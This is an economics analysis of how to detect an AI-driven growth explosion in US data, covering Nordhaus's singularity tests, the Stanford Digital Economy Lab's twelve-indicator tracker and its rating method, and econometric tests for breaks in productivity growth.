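Nordhaus considered this test central but not very discriminating, because productivity growth can rise for many reasons. An economy on the path to explosive growth could also fail the test for decades. Suppose information capital earns 5 percent of income and improves 10 percent a year, and the elasticity is 1.25. If effective information capital per worker grows 12 percent a year, its share of income is 6.3 percent after a decade. Its improvement then directly contributes 0.63 points a year to growth, up from 0.5. Measured TFP growth can swing by several points from year to year, so an increase of 0.13 points would go unnoticed.

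For the capital-output ratio, Nordhaus divided the quantity of private capital, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) adjusts for quality, by the output of the business sector. A pass required a rise at an accelerating pace. The ratio instead fell 0.5 percent a year in 1960–90, 1.2 percent in the 1990s and 0.2 percent in 2000–12, which left it about a quarter lower than in 1960. Information capital did grow faster than output, but by less and less:

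| Growth relative to output, percent a year | 1960–90 | 1990–2000 | 2000–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private capital | −0.5 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| Information-processing equipment | 6.4 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| R&D | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Software | 18.2 | 10.2 | 3.2 |

In the latest BLS figures, capital input and output in private nonfarm business grew at almost the same rate in 2025, so the overall ratio of capital to output changed little. The series differ somewhat because BLS measures the services capital provides, while Nordhaus used the capital stock.

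The fall in the overall ratio is weak evidence because it is unclear in theory which way a partly quality-adjusted ratio should move. The slowdown within information capital is more informative because, in the supply-side model, effective capital grows much faster than output for decades before the explosion, but software's margin over output shrank from 18 percentage points a year to 3. Part of that decline is expected for a new asset, since software barely existed in 1960 and almost any investment produced a huge percentage increase.

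### Consumer spending

On the demand side, Nordhaus used BEA records of consumer spending since 1929, divided into as many as 90 categories. He regressed the change in each category's share of spending on the change in its relative price. A positive coefficient means that the share shrinks as a good gets cheaper. The elasticity is one minus the coefficient, so Baumol's cost euphoria, which requires an elasticity above one, requires a negative coefficient.

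Pooling all periods gives a coefficient of 0.19, which implies an elasticity of about 0.8. The changes over the whole span from 1929 to 2012 give a coefficient of 0.44, which implies an elasticity of about 0.6. Both results are barely statistically significant. For 1990–2013, the coefficient is negative, at −0.17, which implies an elasticity of about 1.2, but chance could easily explain this result.

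Information goods and services follow different patterns. In 1990–2012, information equipment got 21 percent cheaper a year relative to other goods, and its share of spending grew 4.7 percent a year. Video equipment got 11 percent cheaper a year, but its share shrank 1.8 percent a year. Internet service's share grew by far the most, nearly 25 percent a year, though its relative price fell just 5 percent a year. That growth came mostly from households getting internet service for the first time, and the regression cannot separate adoption from a response to price.

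Nordhaus found that shifts in spending lowered consumption growth by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. In the 2015 draft, he calculated the effect for a set of well-measured industries that make up about a third of GDP, and got 0.098 points a year with gasoline and 0.015 without. Gasoline's price follows the oil market, so its swings violate the test's assumption that prices fall because productivity rises. Without gasoline, shifts in spending have hardly affected growth. Nordhaus also concedes that an average over dozens of categories could miss the case that matters, in which a single fast-improving good takes over household spending while the rest show nothing unusual.

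### Capital's share of income

Nordhaus measured capital's share of income from 1948 to 2015, counting all income other than labor compensation. He used one series for the whole economy and another for nonfarm business, which he considers better measured. The whole-economy share had no upward trend before 2000. From 2000 it rose about 0.47 percentage points a year, and the nonfarm business share rose 0.42. Both changes in trend are far too large to be chance variation around a straight line. BLS figures for 2025 imply a share of about 38 percent in private nonfarm business, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported in July 2026 that the upward trend was continuing.

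Whether this counts as a pass depends on why capital's share rose. Nordhaus acknowledged that economists lacked a good explanation and called for research into whether better capital, particularly information capital, was responsible. The supply-side model allows a rough check. In the model, the ratio of capital's share to labor's always grows more slowly than effective capital per unit of labor. At a capital share of 40 percent, a rise of 0.47 percentage points a year means that this ratio grows about 2.0 percent a year. But measured capital grew only 1.6 percentage points faster than measured labor in 2025. At that pace, the ratio would grow only 1.6 percent a year even with an infinite elasticity of substitution. Either capital is improving much faster than the statistics show, or much of the increase in its share has another cause.

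Housing is one possible explanation for the rise in capital's share. Homeowners pay no rent, but national accountants estimate what they would have paid and count it as output. Little of it goes to workers, so a rise in rents raises capital's share without any automation. Nordhaus cites Matthew Rognlie's 2015 work on this effect. But housing can account for only part of the rise since 2000, because the trend in capital's share changed nearly as much in the nonfarm business series, which leaves out owner-occupied homes.

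Market power is another possible explanation for a rising capital share. Suppose a firm pays $60 in wages and $30 for the use of its equipment and buildings, and sells its output for $100. Nordhaus's measure counts the remaining $40 as capital income, although only $30 is a return on capital and $10 is pure profit. If competition weakens and the firm can charge $110 for the same output, the measured capital share rises from 40 to 45 percent, even though the firm has bought no machines and replaced no workers.

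The accounting treatment of intellectual property also affects capital's share. BEA has counted R&D spending as investment since 2013 and applies the rule to earlier years too. Suppose an economy has $100 of output, of which workers receive $62. If its firms also spend $3 on R&D that statisticians used to treat as a running cost, counting it as investment raises output to $103 while wages stay at $62, so capital's share rises from 38 to nearly 40 percent. If R&D were a constant fraction of output, the rule would raise the share in every year without changing its trend. But intellectual property has been growing relative to output, so the rule also makes the trend steeper.

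Depreciation can also raise capital's share of income, even if capital's owners end up no richer. Nordhaus's measure of capital income includes the money firms need to replace worn-out or obsolete assets. Computers and software lose their value within years and buildings over decades, so an economy that shifts toward information capital must set aside more of its output for replacement. Albrecht expects AI to strengthen this effect, since each new model makes the previous one less valuable.

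The measure also includes the earnings of the self-employed, which are partly pay for their own work. Nordhaus therefore treats the observed increase as an upper bound. Attributing the increase to automation would call for evidence that effective capital was growing rapidly at the same time, but the capital-output test showed no sign of that.

### Information capital's share of the capital stock

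For his other positive result, Nordhaus calculated information capital as a percentage of the current value of all private fixed assets, including houses.

| Share of private fixed assets | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-processing equipment | 1.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| of which computers | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Intellectual property | 2.8% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| of which software | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
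| of which R&D | 1.5% | 2.8% | 3.6% |

The combined share of equipment and intellectual property was 4.6 percent in 1960, 9.1 percent in 1990 and 10.1 percent in 2012. It passes the test because it rose, but most of the rise came before 1990, and the equipment part has fallen since. Intellectual property is also a broad category, and more than half of it in 2012 was R&D, which covers new drugs as well as new software.

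Investment in AI may have changed these trends since then. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, information-processing equipment has recovered to its early-2000s share of business equipment, and software and R&D still make up a growing share of business assets.

These figures also show how far the US economy is from the model's, where all capital improves like computers. If every asset earned the same return, information capital would have received about a tenth of capital income in 2012, or roughly 4 percent of national income. The true figure is higher, since assets that lose value quickly must earn more while they last. Even so, only a small part of capital's 40 percent share came from the capital that drives the explosion in the model.

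### From a trend to a date

Nordhaus used the two positive results to estimate dates for the singularity. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year, his threshold for the singularity, when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent. The US share was about 40 percent in 2015 and, rising 0.47 points a year, would reach 80 percent in 2100. He allows 20 years either way, depending on the sample period. His summary table rounds this to "100 years", although 2100 was 83 years away when he wrote. He calls the exercise primitive but useful for perspective.

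The date is much less certain than the 20-year margin suggests. The table below starts from a share of 40 percent and changes only the assumption about how that share rises.

| Assumption | Share after 10 years | Years to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 0.47 points a year | 44.7% | 85 |
| Straight line, 0.19 points a year | 41.9% | 211 |
| Ratio of capital's share to labor's keeps growing 2.0% a year | 44.8% | 92 |
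| Yearly gain starts at 0.47 points and grows 2% a year | 45.1% | 50 |
| Yearly gain grows 5% a year | 45.9% | 34 |
| Yearly gain grows 10% a year | 47.5% | 24 |
| Supply-side model, fitted to the same starting trend | 45.2% | 57 |

The second row uses Nordhaus's estimate for a trend change in 1990 instead of 2000. Moving the date by a decade delays the singularity by more than a century. Nordhaus also used the whole-economy figure, although he considers nonfarm business better measured. At the nonfarm rate of 0.42 points a year, the same increase takes 95 years. His regression also has a downward trend of 0.10 points a year in nonfarm business for the whole period. If the 0.42 is a change from that trend, as is usual in regressions of this type, the net rise is 0.32 points a year and the increase takes 125 years.

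For the last row, the elasticity is 1.25 and labor is constant. The capital stock initially grows 2 percent a year, because saving is 10 percent of the stock and depreciation is 8 percent. Capital must then improve 7.8 percent a year for its share to start rising at the observed rate. The share reaches 80 percent after about 57 years, when output is growing just over 20 percent a year. The straight line is therefore inconsistent with the model that supplies the 80 percent threshold, in which faster growth raises investment and so speeds up the rise in capital's share. The share in the model is only half a percentage point above the straight line after ten years and about two points above it after twenty, so an economist would need decades of data to tell the two apart.

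The fitted model fails the capital-output test badly, so those 57 years are not a forecast. The model requires effective capital to outgrow output by nearly 6 percent a year from the start, but the capital-output ratio Nordhaus measured was falling slightly. The model could fit only if BEA's quality adjustments missed most of the improvement in capital.

Capital's share could also stop rising. Albrecht argues that a rise in the share requires far weaker assumptions than a rise all the way to 100 percent. People save only if the return compensates them for waiting, and he puts the required return at 3 to 5 percent a year after depreciation. If returns fall to that level as capital accumulates, accumulation stops, and capital's share might settle at 50, 60 or 70 percent, all below Nordhaus's threshold. In Nordhaus's model, returns don't fall because capital keeps improving at a constant rate.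 The two therefore disagree partly about whether capital can improve indefinitely without running into a shortage of land, energy or something else.

For information capital, Nordhaus switched from extending a straight line to extending the growth rate of its share in 1960–2012. He reports only that the share would take more than a century to reach 80 percent. The combined figures above imply about 137 years at that rate, about 440 at the slower rate of 1990–2012, and about 660 on a straight line through 1960 and 2012. The 80 percent threshold has no clear meaning here either. It comes from a simulation of capital's share of income in an economy where all capital is information capital, so it doesn't show how much of a mixed capital stock should consist of computers and software.

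Even for income, the threshold applies only if capital's share rises for the reason in the model. With labor constant, output growth equals capital's share times the growth of effective capital, so at a share of 80 percent, effective capital has to grow 25 percent a year for output to grow 20 percent. If monopoly profits or rents had raised the measured share to 80 percent, capital would not have to grow that fast. With an 80 percent weight on capital, and with inputs and TFP growing as they did in 2025, output would grow about 3.2 percent a year.

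## The Stanford tracker's twelve indicators

In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a successor to Nordhaus's tests, a public dashboard that rates how strongly each of twelve US statistics points toward explosive growth. The lab first called it the Takeoff Tracker but had renamed it the Transformation Tracker by July. The lab chose direct measures of economic impact over more speculative leading indicators, so AI systems could improve a lot before the ratings change.

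### Changes to Nordhaus's list

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab kept three of Nordhaus's six tests: rising productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital. It dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret, and the capital-output ratio because it is unclear in theory which way the ratio should move. It also dropped the test for productivity gains that standard accounts miss, since regular estimates are hard to find. The lab plans to add that test later with data from its GDP-B project, which estimates how much consumers benefit from goods, including free digital ones.

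These reasons are sound, but the selection affects the score. The three remaining tests include both tests that Nordhaus counted as positive and only one of the three he counted as negative. On his own data, the score would have risen from two positives out of six to two out of three.

The lab then added measures of growth in output and labor productivity, and the real interest rate on ten-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds, which should rise if investors expect much faster growth. It also divides information capital into three indicators: information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment, software as a share of software and R&D combined, and software and R&D as a share of all business assets. The other additions are two measures of capital's share along supply chains and two of energy use.

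### Supply chains and energy

A company's own accounts can hide how much labor goes into its product. Suppose a company sells a server for $100. It spends $60 on parts and $10 on wages, and the owners of its factory and equipment receive the other $30. Of the $40 left after paying for parts, 75 percent goes to capital. But if the maker of the parts divides its revenue equally between capital and labor, capital receives another $30 there, so its share of the full $100 is 60 percent. The lab calls this the network-adjusted private capital share. For any product, the calculation is

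capital's share of the price = capital income per dollar of sales + the sum, over all inputs, of (spending on the input per dollar of sales × capital's share of the input's price)

Each input has inputs of its own, so the equations for all industries have to be solved together.

At a share of 100 percent, machines would be making machines with no paid labor at any stage of the chain, which the lab describes as a full self-replication loop. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a blog post, estimates how fast such an economy could grow using US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. It estimates that the economy could double in about a year, assuming full automation, no other technological improvement and a concentration of production in the industries most important for self-replication. A self-replication loop could form in one industry while capital's share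 of national income was still near 40 percent, which is a reason to watch industries separately.

The lab tracks the share for electronics manufacturing and the highest share in any sector. The highest share is harder to interpret because some industries, such as renting out buildings, need few workers for reasons unrelated to AI. Electronics is closer to the self-replication scenario, but much of its supply chain lies outside the United States, so American data alone are not enough to determine how much labor the chain still needs.

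The energy indicators are the growth rates of primary energy consumption and electricity generation. The lab expects a rapidly growing stock of machines, especially computers, to need more energy even if AI systems become much more efficient. Electricity is the more sensitive measure because data centers run on it. Primary energy also includes fuel for cars and heating, and the energy that power stations lose as heat. Replacing a coal plant with a more efficient gas plant can therefore reduce primary energy use without reducing the electricity supply. Neither indicator is specific to AI, since hot summers, electric cars and new factories also raise electricity use. Generation could also grow slowly during an AI boom if data centers had to wait for new power plants.

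### How the lab rates an indicator

The lab first converts each indicator so that an increase points toward transformation. Shares cannot exceed 100 percent, so the lab replaces each share s with its logit, the logarithm of the odds:

logit of s = ln(s ÷ (1 − s))

A capital share of 40 percent becomes −0.41, and a share of 80 percent becomes 1.39. The odds grow at a steady rate in the supply-side model, so they follow a straight line on this scale.

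The lab then fits a straight line to the data up to 2019, typically starting in 1997. Deviations from such a line tend to last. If interest rates are unusually high this year, for example, they will probably be high next year too. The model therefore has autocorrelated errors:

indicator in period t = a + bt + u(t)

u(t) = φ₁u(t − 1) + … + φₚu(t − p) + a new random shock

Here a and b define the line, u is the deviation from it, and the φ coefficients measure how much of each past deviation carries over. The lab chooses the number of past periods, p, from the same data. With one past period and φ at 0.8, an indicator that is 1 point above its line will on average be 0.8 points above it in the next period and 0.64 in the one after. This persistence widens the indicator's normal range. In the example, its standard deviation is 1.67 times that of the shocks.

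The fitted line is an estimate, because different shocks in the same 23 years would have produced a different line. The lab accounts for this uncertainty with a bootstrap. It generates many artificial histories from the fitted model, refits the model to each one, and uses each refitted model to simulate the years after 2019.

The lab holds the line flat at its fitted 2010 value instead of extending it past 2019 as an ordinary forecast would, so the simulations fluctuate around that level. It then compares the one-year average of the actual data with the one-year averages of the simulations. An actual average at or below the 20th percentile is contradictory evidence, and one between the 20th and 80th percentiles is neutral. Values from the 80th percentile up to the 95th are mild evidence, and values at the 95th or above are strong evidence.

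### The ratings of July 2026

On July 1, 2026, two indicators rated strong, four mild, six neutral and none contradictory.

| Indicator | Rating | Lab's description |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share of income | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Software and R&D, share of business assets | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Real interest rate | Mild | Elevated, but not decisively outside the historical range |
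| Information-processing equipment, share of business equipment | Mild | Back to levels of the early 2000s |
| Software, share of software and R&D | Mild | Has recovered since the pandemic and is rising |
| Electricity generation growth | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
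| Labor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Supply-chain capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Supply-chain capital share, highest sector | Neutral | Flat, below an earlier peak |
| Primary energy consumption growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |

The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation". All three measures of output and productivity growth, the most direct signs of a growth explosion, are rated neutral. The strong ratings come from the same two trends that passed Nordhaus's tests, so they mostly extend evidence he already had.

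Only the real interest rate's rating had changed since the launch in June, when the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated it neutral. The indicator's written description stayed the same, which shows how a small movement across a cut-off can change a category. The lab plans to update the ratings monthly, but in late August the latest were still those of July 1, and its promised working paper on the method had not appeared. The lab's research note *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), revised on August 10, still gives the count for May: two strong, three mild and seven neutral.

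### Running twelve tests at once

An indicator that has only fluctuated around its 2010 level has a 20 percent chance of being rated mild or strong. Twelve such indicators would produce 2.4 of these ratings on average, including 0.6 strong ones. The tracker has six mild or strong ratings. If the indicators were independent, six or more would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time.

But the indicators overlap. Output growth is roughly the growth of labor productivity plus the growth of hours worked, and labor productivity growth includes TFP growth. Software is part of two indicators, and power stations consume much of the country's primary energy. If the twelve indicators behaved like six pairs whose members always received the same rating, six or more mild or strong ratings would occur by chance about 10 percent of the time. With four groups of three, the figure would be 18 percent.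 The overlap also weakens the negative evidence, because three neutral ratings on related growth measures are weaker evidence than three independent ones.

Short samples probably make false alarms more common than the cut-offs imply. Estimates from a couple of decades of data tend to understate how long deviations last, which makes the simulated range too narrow. If φ is 0.8 but the estimate is 0.6, the range is 25 percent too narrow. The chance of a false strong rating then rises from 5 to 11 percent, and that of a false rating of mild or higher from 20 to 26 percent. The bootstrap does not fix this, because each artificial history is as short as the real one. The information-capital shares are the most exposed to this bias, since BEA publishes the underlying capital stocks only once a year. The lab does not mention a correction in its description of the method.

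A common remedy for multiple tests is to make each one stricter. To keep the chance of any false strong rating to 5 percent or less, the lab would have to raise the cut-off for strong evidence from the 95th percentile to about the 99.6th. But an indicator that had really moved by two standard deviations would then rate strong only 26 percent of the time, instead of 64 percent. The lab tracks many indicators to avoid relying too heavily on one, and it judges them together without a formula. Monthly updates make false alarms more likely over time, because an indicator near a cut-off has a new chance to cross it every month.

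### The choice of a flat forecast

The lab gives two reasons for holding the forecast at its 2010 level. It thinks an indicator that was falling before 2019 should have to return to a higher level before it counts as evidence. It also counts the persistence of an upward trend as evidence, even if the indicator only keeps the gains it made between 2010 and 2019.

Labor productivity illustrates the first reason. Its growth averaged 2.7 percent a year in 2000–07 and 1.5 percent in 2007–19. A straight line fitted to those averages passes through 1.9 percent in 2010 and 0.5 percent in 2026. Output per hour grew 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is close to 1.9 percent but well above 0.5. If the lab extended the falling line, it could rate ordinary growth as mild evidence of an explosion.

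The second reason is less convincing for detecting the effects of recent AI. The table shows the chance of each rating for an indicator that continued its old trend, assuming a normal distribution. The trend's total movement since 2010 is given in standard deviations of the forecast.

| Movement since 2010 | Contradictory | Neutral | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down 1 | 56% | 40% | 3% | under 1% |
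| None | 20% | 60% | 15% | 5% |
| Up 1 | 3% | 40% | 30% | 26% |
| Up 2 | under 1% | 12% | 24% | 64% |
| Up 3 | under 1% | 2% | 7% | 91% |

An indicator that rises smoothly will therefore almost certainly rate strong, whether or not anything changed after 2019. If it rose steadily from mid-2010 to mid-2026, more than three quarters of the increase came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

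The choice is easier to defend if the question is whether the economy has been moving toward automation-driven growth for decades, because the supply-side model predicts a long, gradual rise in the capital share. But such a rise could also have causes other than automation.

Extending the old trends would probably change ratings in both directions. The two strong ratings might well become neutral, because the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that those trends are continuing, not steepening. Software's share of software and R&D might also lose its mild rating, since it rose from about 20 percent in 1990 to 31 percent in 2012, according to Nordhaus's figures. The share of information-processing equipment fell between 2000 and 2015, according to the lab, and real interest rates fell over most of the sample period. Both indicators could instead move from mild to strong if the lab compared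 them with a line that kept falling.

A stricter test would extend the rising trends and hold the falling ones flat. The real interest rate and the equipment share would keep their mild ratings, and electricity would too if its growth was not already trending upward before 2019. The tracker would then have perhaps three or four mild ratings and no strong ones, not far from the 2.4 ratings of mild or higher expected by chance.

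### What a real change would do to the ratings

The tracker would easily detect a true explosion in growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme case in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year, and labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Capital's share would rise 15 points in about four years, roughly eight times as fast as the trend Nordhaus measured. The paper's modest scenario would be much harder to detect, because AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

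A historic improvement in productivity could also go unnoticed for a while. Suppose the forecast for labor productivity growth has a standard deviation of one percentage point. If growth rose by one point and stayed there, the indicator would rate mild or strong in only 56 percent of years, and strong in 26 percent.

The information-capital indicators may respond sooner, because companies have to build data centers before they can use them. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 2.3 percent of US GDP in the first nine months of 2026, up from 1.33 percent in 2025, although some of the money goes abroad. Server purchases should raise the share of information-processing equipment. But servers and data-center buildings also add to total business assets without counting as software or R&D. Unless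 spending on software and R&D keeps pace, the AI boom could lower their share of business assets, one of the two indicators that now rate strong.

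## Tests for breaks in productivity growth

The Stanford tracker compares new data with a baseline fixed before the pandemic. Economists also have older tests for structural breaks, which are lasting changes in average growth, and these tests can look for more than one break in a long series. They have helped date three breaks in US productivity growth since the Second World War. They work much less well for the past few years, because a change in average growth takes a long time to stand out from ordinary fluctuations.

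### A change at a known date

In the simplest case, an economist suspects a single change and picks the date in advance. The regression is

growth in year t = a + d × D(t) + e(t)

D(t) equals 0 up to the chosen date and 1 afterwards. The coefficient a is average growth before the break, d is the change in the average, and e(t) is whatever else moved growth that year. Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. The economist estimates the equation twice, once with d forced to zero and once with d free, and compares the sums of squared errors, S₀ and S₁:

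F = (S₀ − S₁) ÷ [S₁ ÷ (n − 2)]

Here n is the number of years. If the average never changed, allowing for a break improves the fit only by chance, and in a long series F exceeds 3.84 only 5 percent of the time.

Suppose growth averages 1.5 percent for 12 years and 2.5 percent for the next 12, and annual growth varies around those averages with a standard deviation of 1.25 points. F is then about 3.84, so a one-point rise that had lasted 12 years would barely reach the threshold. The correct threshold for a series as short as 24 years is slightly higher, at 4.3, and the rise would fall short of it.

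Real data add complications. Growth in one period often depends on growth in the period before, so the econometrician Bruce Hansen starts his lecture slides (Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*) from a model that allows for this:

growth(t) = ρ × growth(t − 1) + μ(t) + e(t)

Average growth in this model is μ/(1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.2, a rise in μ from 1.2 to 2.0 takes average growth from 1.5 to 2.5 percent. The typical size of the errors can also change, as it did in 2020. An economist who assumes it is constant may misjudge how unusual a recent average is.

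### Searching for the date

The ordinary threshold no longer applies if the economist uses the data to choose which date to test. Even a series with a constant average has runs of good and bad years, and a search across all dates will pick the one where the averages before and after differ most clearly. An economist who searched this way and kept the threshold at 3.84 would find a break in roughly 40 percent of series that have none. In 1993, Donald Andrews worked out the correct critical values for the largest F. If one coefficient can change and the search leaves out the first and last 15 percent of the sample, the largest F has to exceed about 8.7.

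The economist does not look for breaks near the ends of the data because an average over a few years is too unreliable for comparison. This excludes the years in which AI could have had an effect. In data from 1947 to 2026, the last 15 percent is 12 years, so the standard search cannot find a break later than 2014. Shortening the excluded period raises the critical value further.

The best estimate of the break date is the one with the smallest S₁. The estimate is more precise when the break is large relative to the noise. By Jushan Bai's approximation, a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 11 × (s/d)² years to each side, where s is the standard deviation of annual growth around its average and d is the size of the break. If s is 1.25 points and d is one point, the interval extends about 17 years to each side. Adding data from distant decades hardly helps, because only the years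 around a break contain much information about when it happened.

### Several breaks

A search for a single break can miss breaks that offset each other. Suppose growth is 3 percent for 25 years, 1.5 percent for the next 25 and 3 percent for 25 more. A test at the first change compares 3 percent with an average of 2.25 percent over the 50 years afterwards, so the measured drop is half the true one.

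In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published a procedure for finding multiple breaks. For each possible number of breaks, it finds the set of dates that leaves the smallest total squared error. The economist then tests whether one break fits significantly better than none, then two better than one, and stops when another break doesn't improve the fit enough. Each added break needs its own strict critical value because the procedure has again searched for the best date. Each segment also has to be reasonably long, so the Bai-Perron test also can't detect breaks near the end of the sample.

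The method gives substantial evidence of breaks in 10 of 15 countries. Six of those 10, including Canada, France and Japan, slowed between 1969 and 1972, while the breaks in Germany and Norway came around 1979. The dates of American breaks are therefore a poor guide to breaks in other economies, even rich ones.

### Switching regimes and drifting trends

Break tests treat every shift as a one-off event. In a regime-switching model, the economy instead alternates between a few states, such as fast and slow growth, with some probability of moving between them each period. The model estimates the probability that the economy is in each state in each period.

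That estimate can move slowly. Suppose growth averages 3 percent in the fast regime and 1.5 percent in the slow one, s is 1.25, and the economist starts out 90 percent sure of the slow regime. A year of 3 percent growth is about twice as likely under the fast regime as under the slow one, so it roughly doubles the odds of the fast regime. Ignoring further switches, the probability of the fast regime is 19 percent after one such year, 49 percent after three and 80 percent after five.

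In *Tracking the New Economy* (2007), James Kahn and Robert Rich reduced the time needed to detect a change in productivity growth by using other data too. Growth theory implies that consumption and workers' pay follow the same long-run trend as productivity, and people who expect to be richer may start spending early. Kahn and Rich therefore estimated one common trend that could switch between fast and slow growth. They found a switch to slow growth in the early 1970s and back to fast growth in the mid-1990s, and concluded that productivity data alone could not establish either switch. They calculated that their method would have detected the second switch within two years. In the example above, adding two independent and equally informative signals would raise the probability to 89 percent after two years instead of six.

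A two-regime model estimated from past data could misclassify growth caused by transformative AI. If growth rose to 6 percent, the model would assign a probability of nearly 100 percent to its fast regime, where growth is about 3 percent. To capture the faster growth, an economist would have to add a third regime, with no historical data from which to estimate it.

The last type of model lets average growth drift:

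growth(t) = trend(t) + e(t)

trend(t) = trend(t − 1) + v(t)

Here e(t) is temporary and v(t) is permanent. When growth exceeds the estimated trend, the economist attributes part of the surprise to each. If e has a standard deviation of 1.25 points and v of 0.25, the estimated trend moves by 18 percent of each surprise. If growth suddenly and permanently rises by one point, the estimate rises by 0.45 points after three years and 0.63 after five. How fast the estimate adjusts depends on the assumed size of v, which is hard to estimate. Standard methods often put it at exactly zero even when the trend moves, so James Stock and Mark Watson developed a correction in 1998. Their method detects a moving trend in 13 of the same 15 countries.

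### The shifts that the tests found

These methods give broadly similar results for US data since 1947: a slowdown in the early 1970s, a revival in the mid-1990s and another slowdown in the mid-2000s. The table shows approximate average growth of output per hour in nonfarm business, along with the results of applying Bai's approximation to each date with s = 1.25.

| Shift | Growth before | Growth after | 95% range for the date |
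|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | 2.8% | 1.5% | ±10 years |
| Mid-1990s | 1.5% | 3.2% | ±6 years |
| Mid-2000s | 3.2% | 1.5% | ±6 years |

The ranges are rough because the approximation works best when breaks are far apart, and the fast period after 1995 lasted less than a decade. Still, they show that the years economists usually quote, such as 1973 and 1995, are much less certain than they sound. Averages over business cycles obscure the shifts further. For example, the 2.2 percent average for 1990–2000 combines slow years before the revival with fast ones after it.

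Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, applied the new tests to one sector, the manufacturing of durable goods such as cars and computers. The monthly data, documented in Quantargo's *US Labor Productivity*, end in April 2001. Hansen found strong evidence of a break somewhere between 1992 and 1996, and weaker evidence of breaks in the 1960s and early 1980s. He did not find evidence of a break in the early 1970s, when economy-wide data show a prominent slowdown. A break date from one sector may therefore not apply to the whole economy.

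In *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (2015), John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco dated the most recent slowdown to around the start of 2004, several years before the financial crisis that many people had blamed for it. Fernald also maintains a quarterly TFP series that adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. The adjustment removes part of the business cycle, so a change in trend should show up sooner if the adjustment is accurate.

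The slowdown took years to recognize. *Drift and Breaks in Labour Productivity*, with estimates up to about the end of 2004, found that the American acceleration of the 1990s had reached a plateau. It also estimated that trend growth in the eurozone had fallen to 0.9 percent by then, after a decline that began in the early 1980s. Fernald needed another decade of data to show that the American plateau had ended at about that time. Rochelle Edge, Thomas Laubach and John Williams found in 2007 that professional forecasters had also adjusted slowly to the shifts of the 1970s and 1990s. The forecasters' long-run projections changed much as a drifting-trend model's would have, given the data available at the time.

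Even the size of an old shift can remain in dispute. Gordon (2016), in *Okun's Law and Procyclical Productivity Fluctuations*, compared the official figures with an alternative measure and raised the possibility that the surge of 2001–04 was partly a "measurement illusion". If so, the table overstates both growth in the fast period and the slowdown that followed.

### Growth by constant amounts

All these tests assume that an economy without breaks grows by a constant percentage. Thomas Philippon of New York University challenged that baseline in *Additive Growth* (2022). He argued that new ideas add to existing productivity rather than multiply it, so TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year, and that amount rarely increases. He found one such increase in the United States in the 1930s.

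If TFP starts at 100 and gains 1.5 points every year, it grows 1.5 percent in the first year. After 40 years it has reached 160, and the same gain is an increase of only 0.9 percent. If actual TFP grew this way, part of the postwar productivity slowdown would reflect a larger base rather than smaller yearly gains. But such a smooth decline in the growth rate cannot explain a sudden drop around 1973 or a revival in the 1990s.

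What counts as an acceleration today depends on the baseline. US TFP grew an average of 0.9 percent a year between 1987 and 2025, rising from an index of 100 to about 141. If it had risen by the same amount each year instead, its growth rate would have fallen from 1.1 percent at the start of the period to less than 0.8 percent by the end. The 0.8 percent that BLS measured for 2025 is normal against this linear baseline but slightly low against a constant-percentage one. Steady growth of 0.9 percent from now on would count as a slow acceleration against the linear baseline.

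Linear and constant-percentage growth in TFP are hard to tell apart from these years alone. A straight line and a constant-percentage curve with the same endpoints differ by at most 1.5 percent over the 38 years, less than TFP can move in one year. Philippon's case for linear growth depends on much longer series and on many countries. If he is right, economists who expect constant-percentage growth will set the threshold for an acceleration too high, by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points a year in recent US data.

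### How many years a test needs

A test's statistical power is the probability that it detects a change that is real. Suppose average growth before the change is known exactly and each year's deviation is independent. The average over n later years then has a standard error of s/√n. For significance at the 5 percent level, the observed change has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For an 80 percent chance of passing that threshold, the true change d has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting d equal to 2.8 × s/√n and solving for n gives

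years needed = (2.8 × s ÷ d)²

With s at 1.5, detecting a rise of one point takes about 18 years, and detecting a rise of five points takes one year. The right value of s depends on the period. For annual labor productivity growth, it was roughly 1.25 points between the late 1980s and 2019. In FRED's figures for private nonfarm business, it was about 2.3 points in 2020–25, mainly because growth was 5.5 percent in 2020 and −1.6 percent in 2022. The table rounds up to whole years. It includes a rise of 0.7 points because that is the difference in growth between the current business cycle and the last one.

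| Value of s | Rise of 0.7 points | 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (before the pandemic) | 25 years | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 36 years | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| 2.3 (2020–25) | 85 years | 42 | 11 | 2 |

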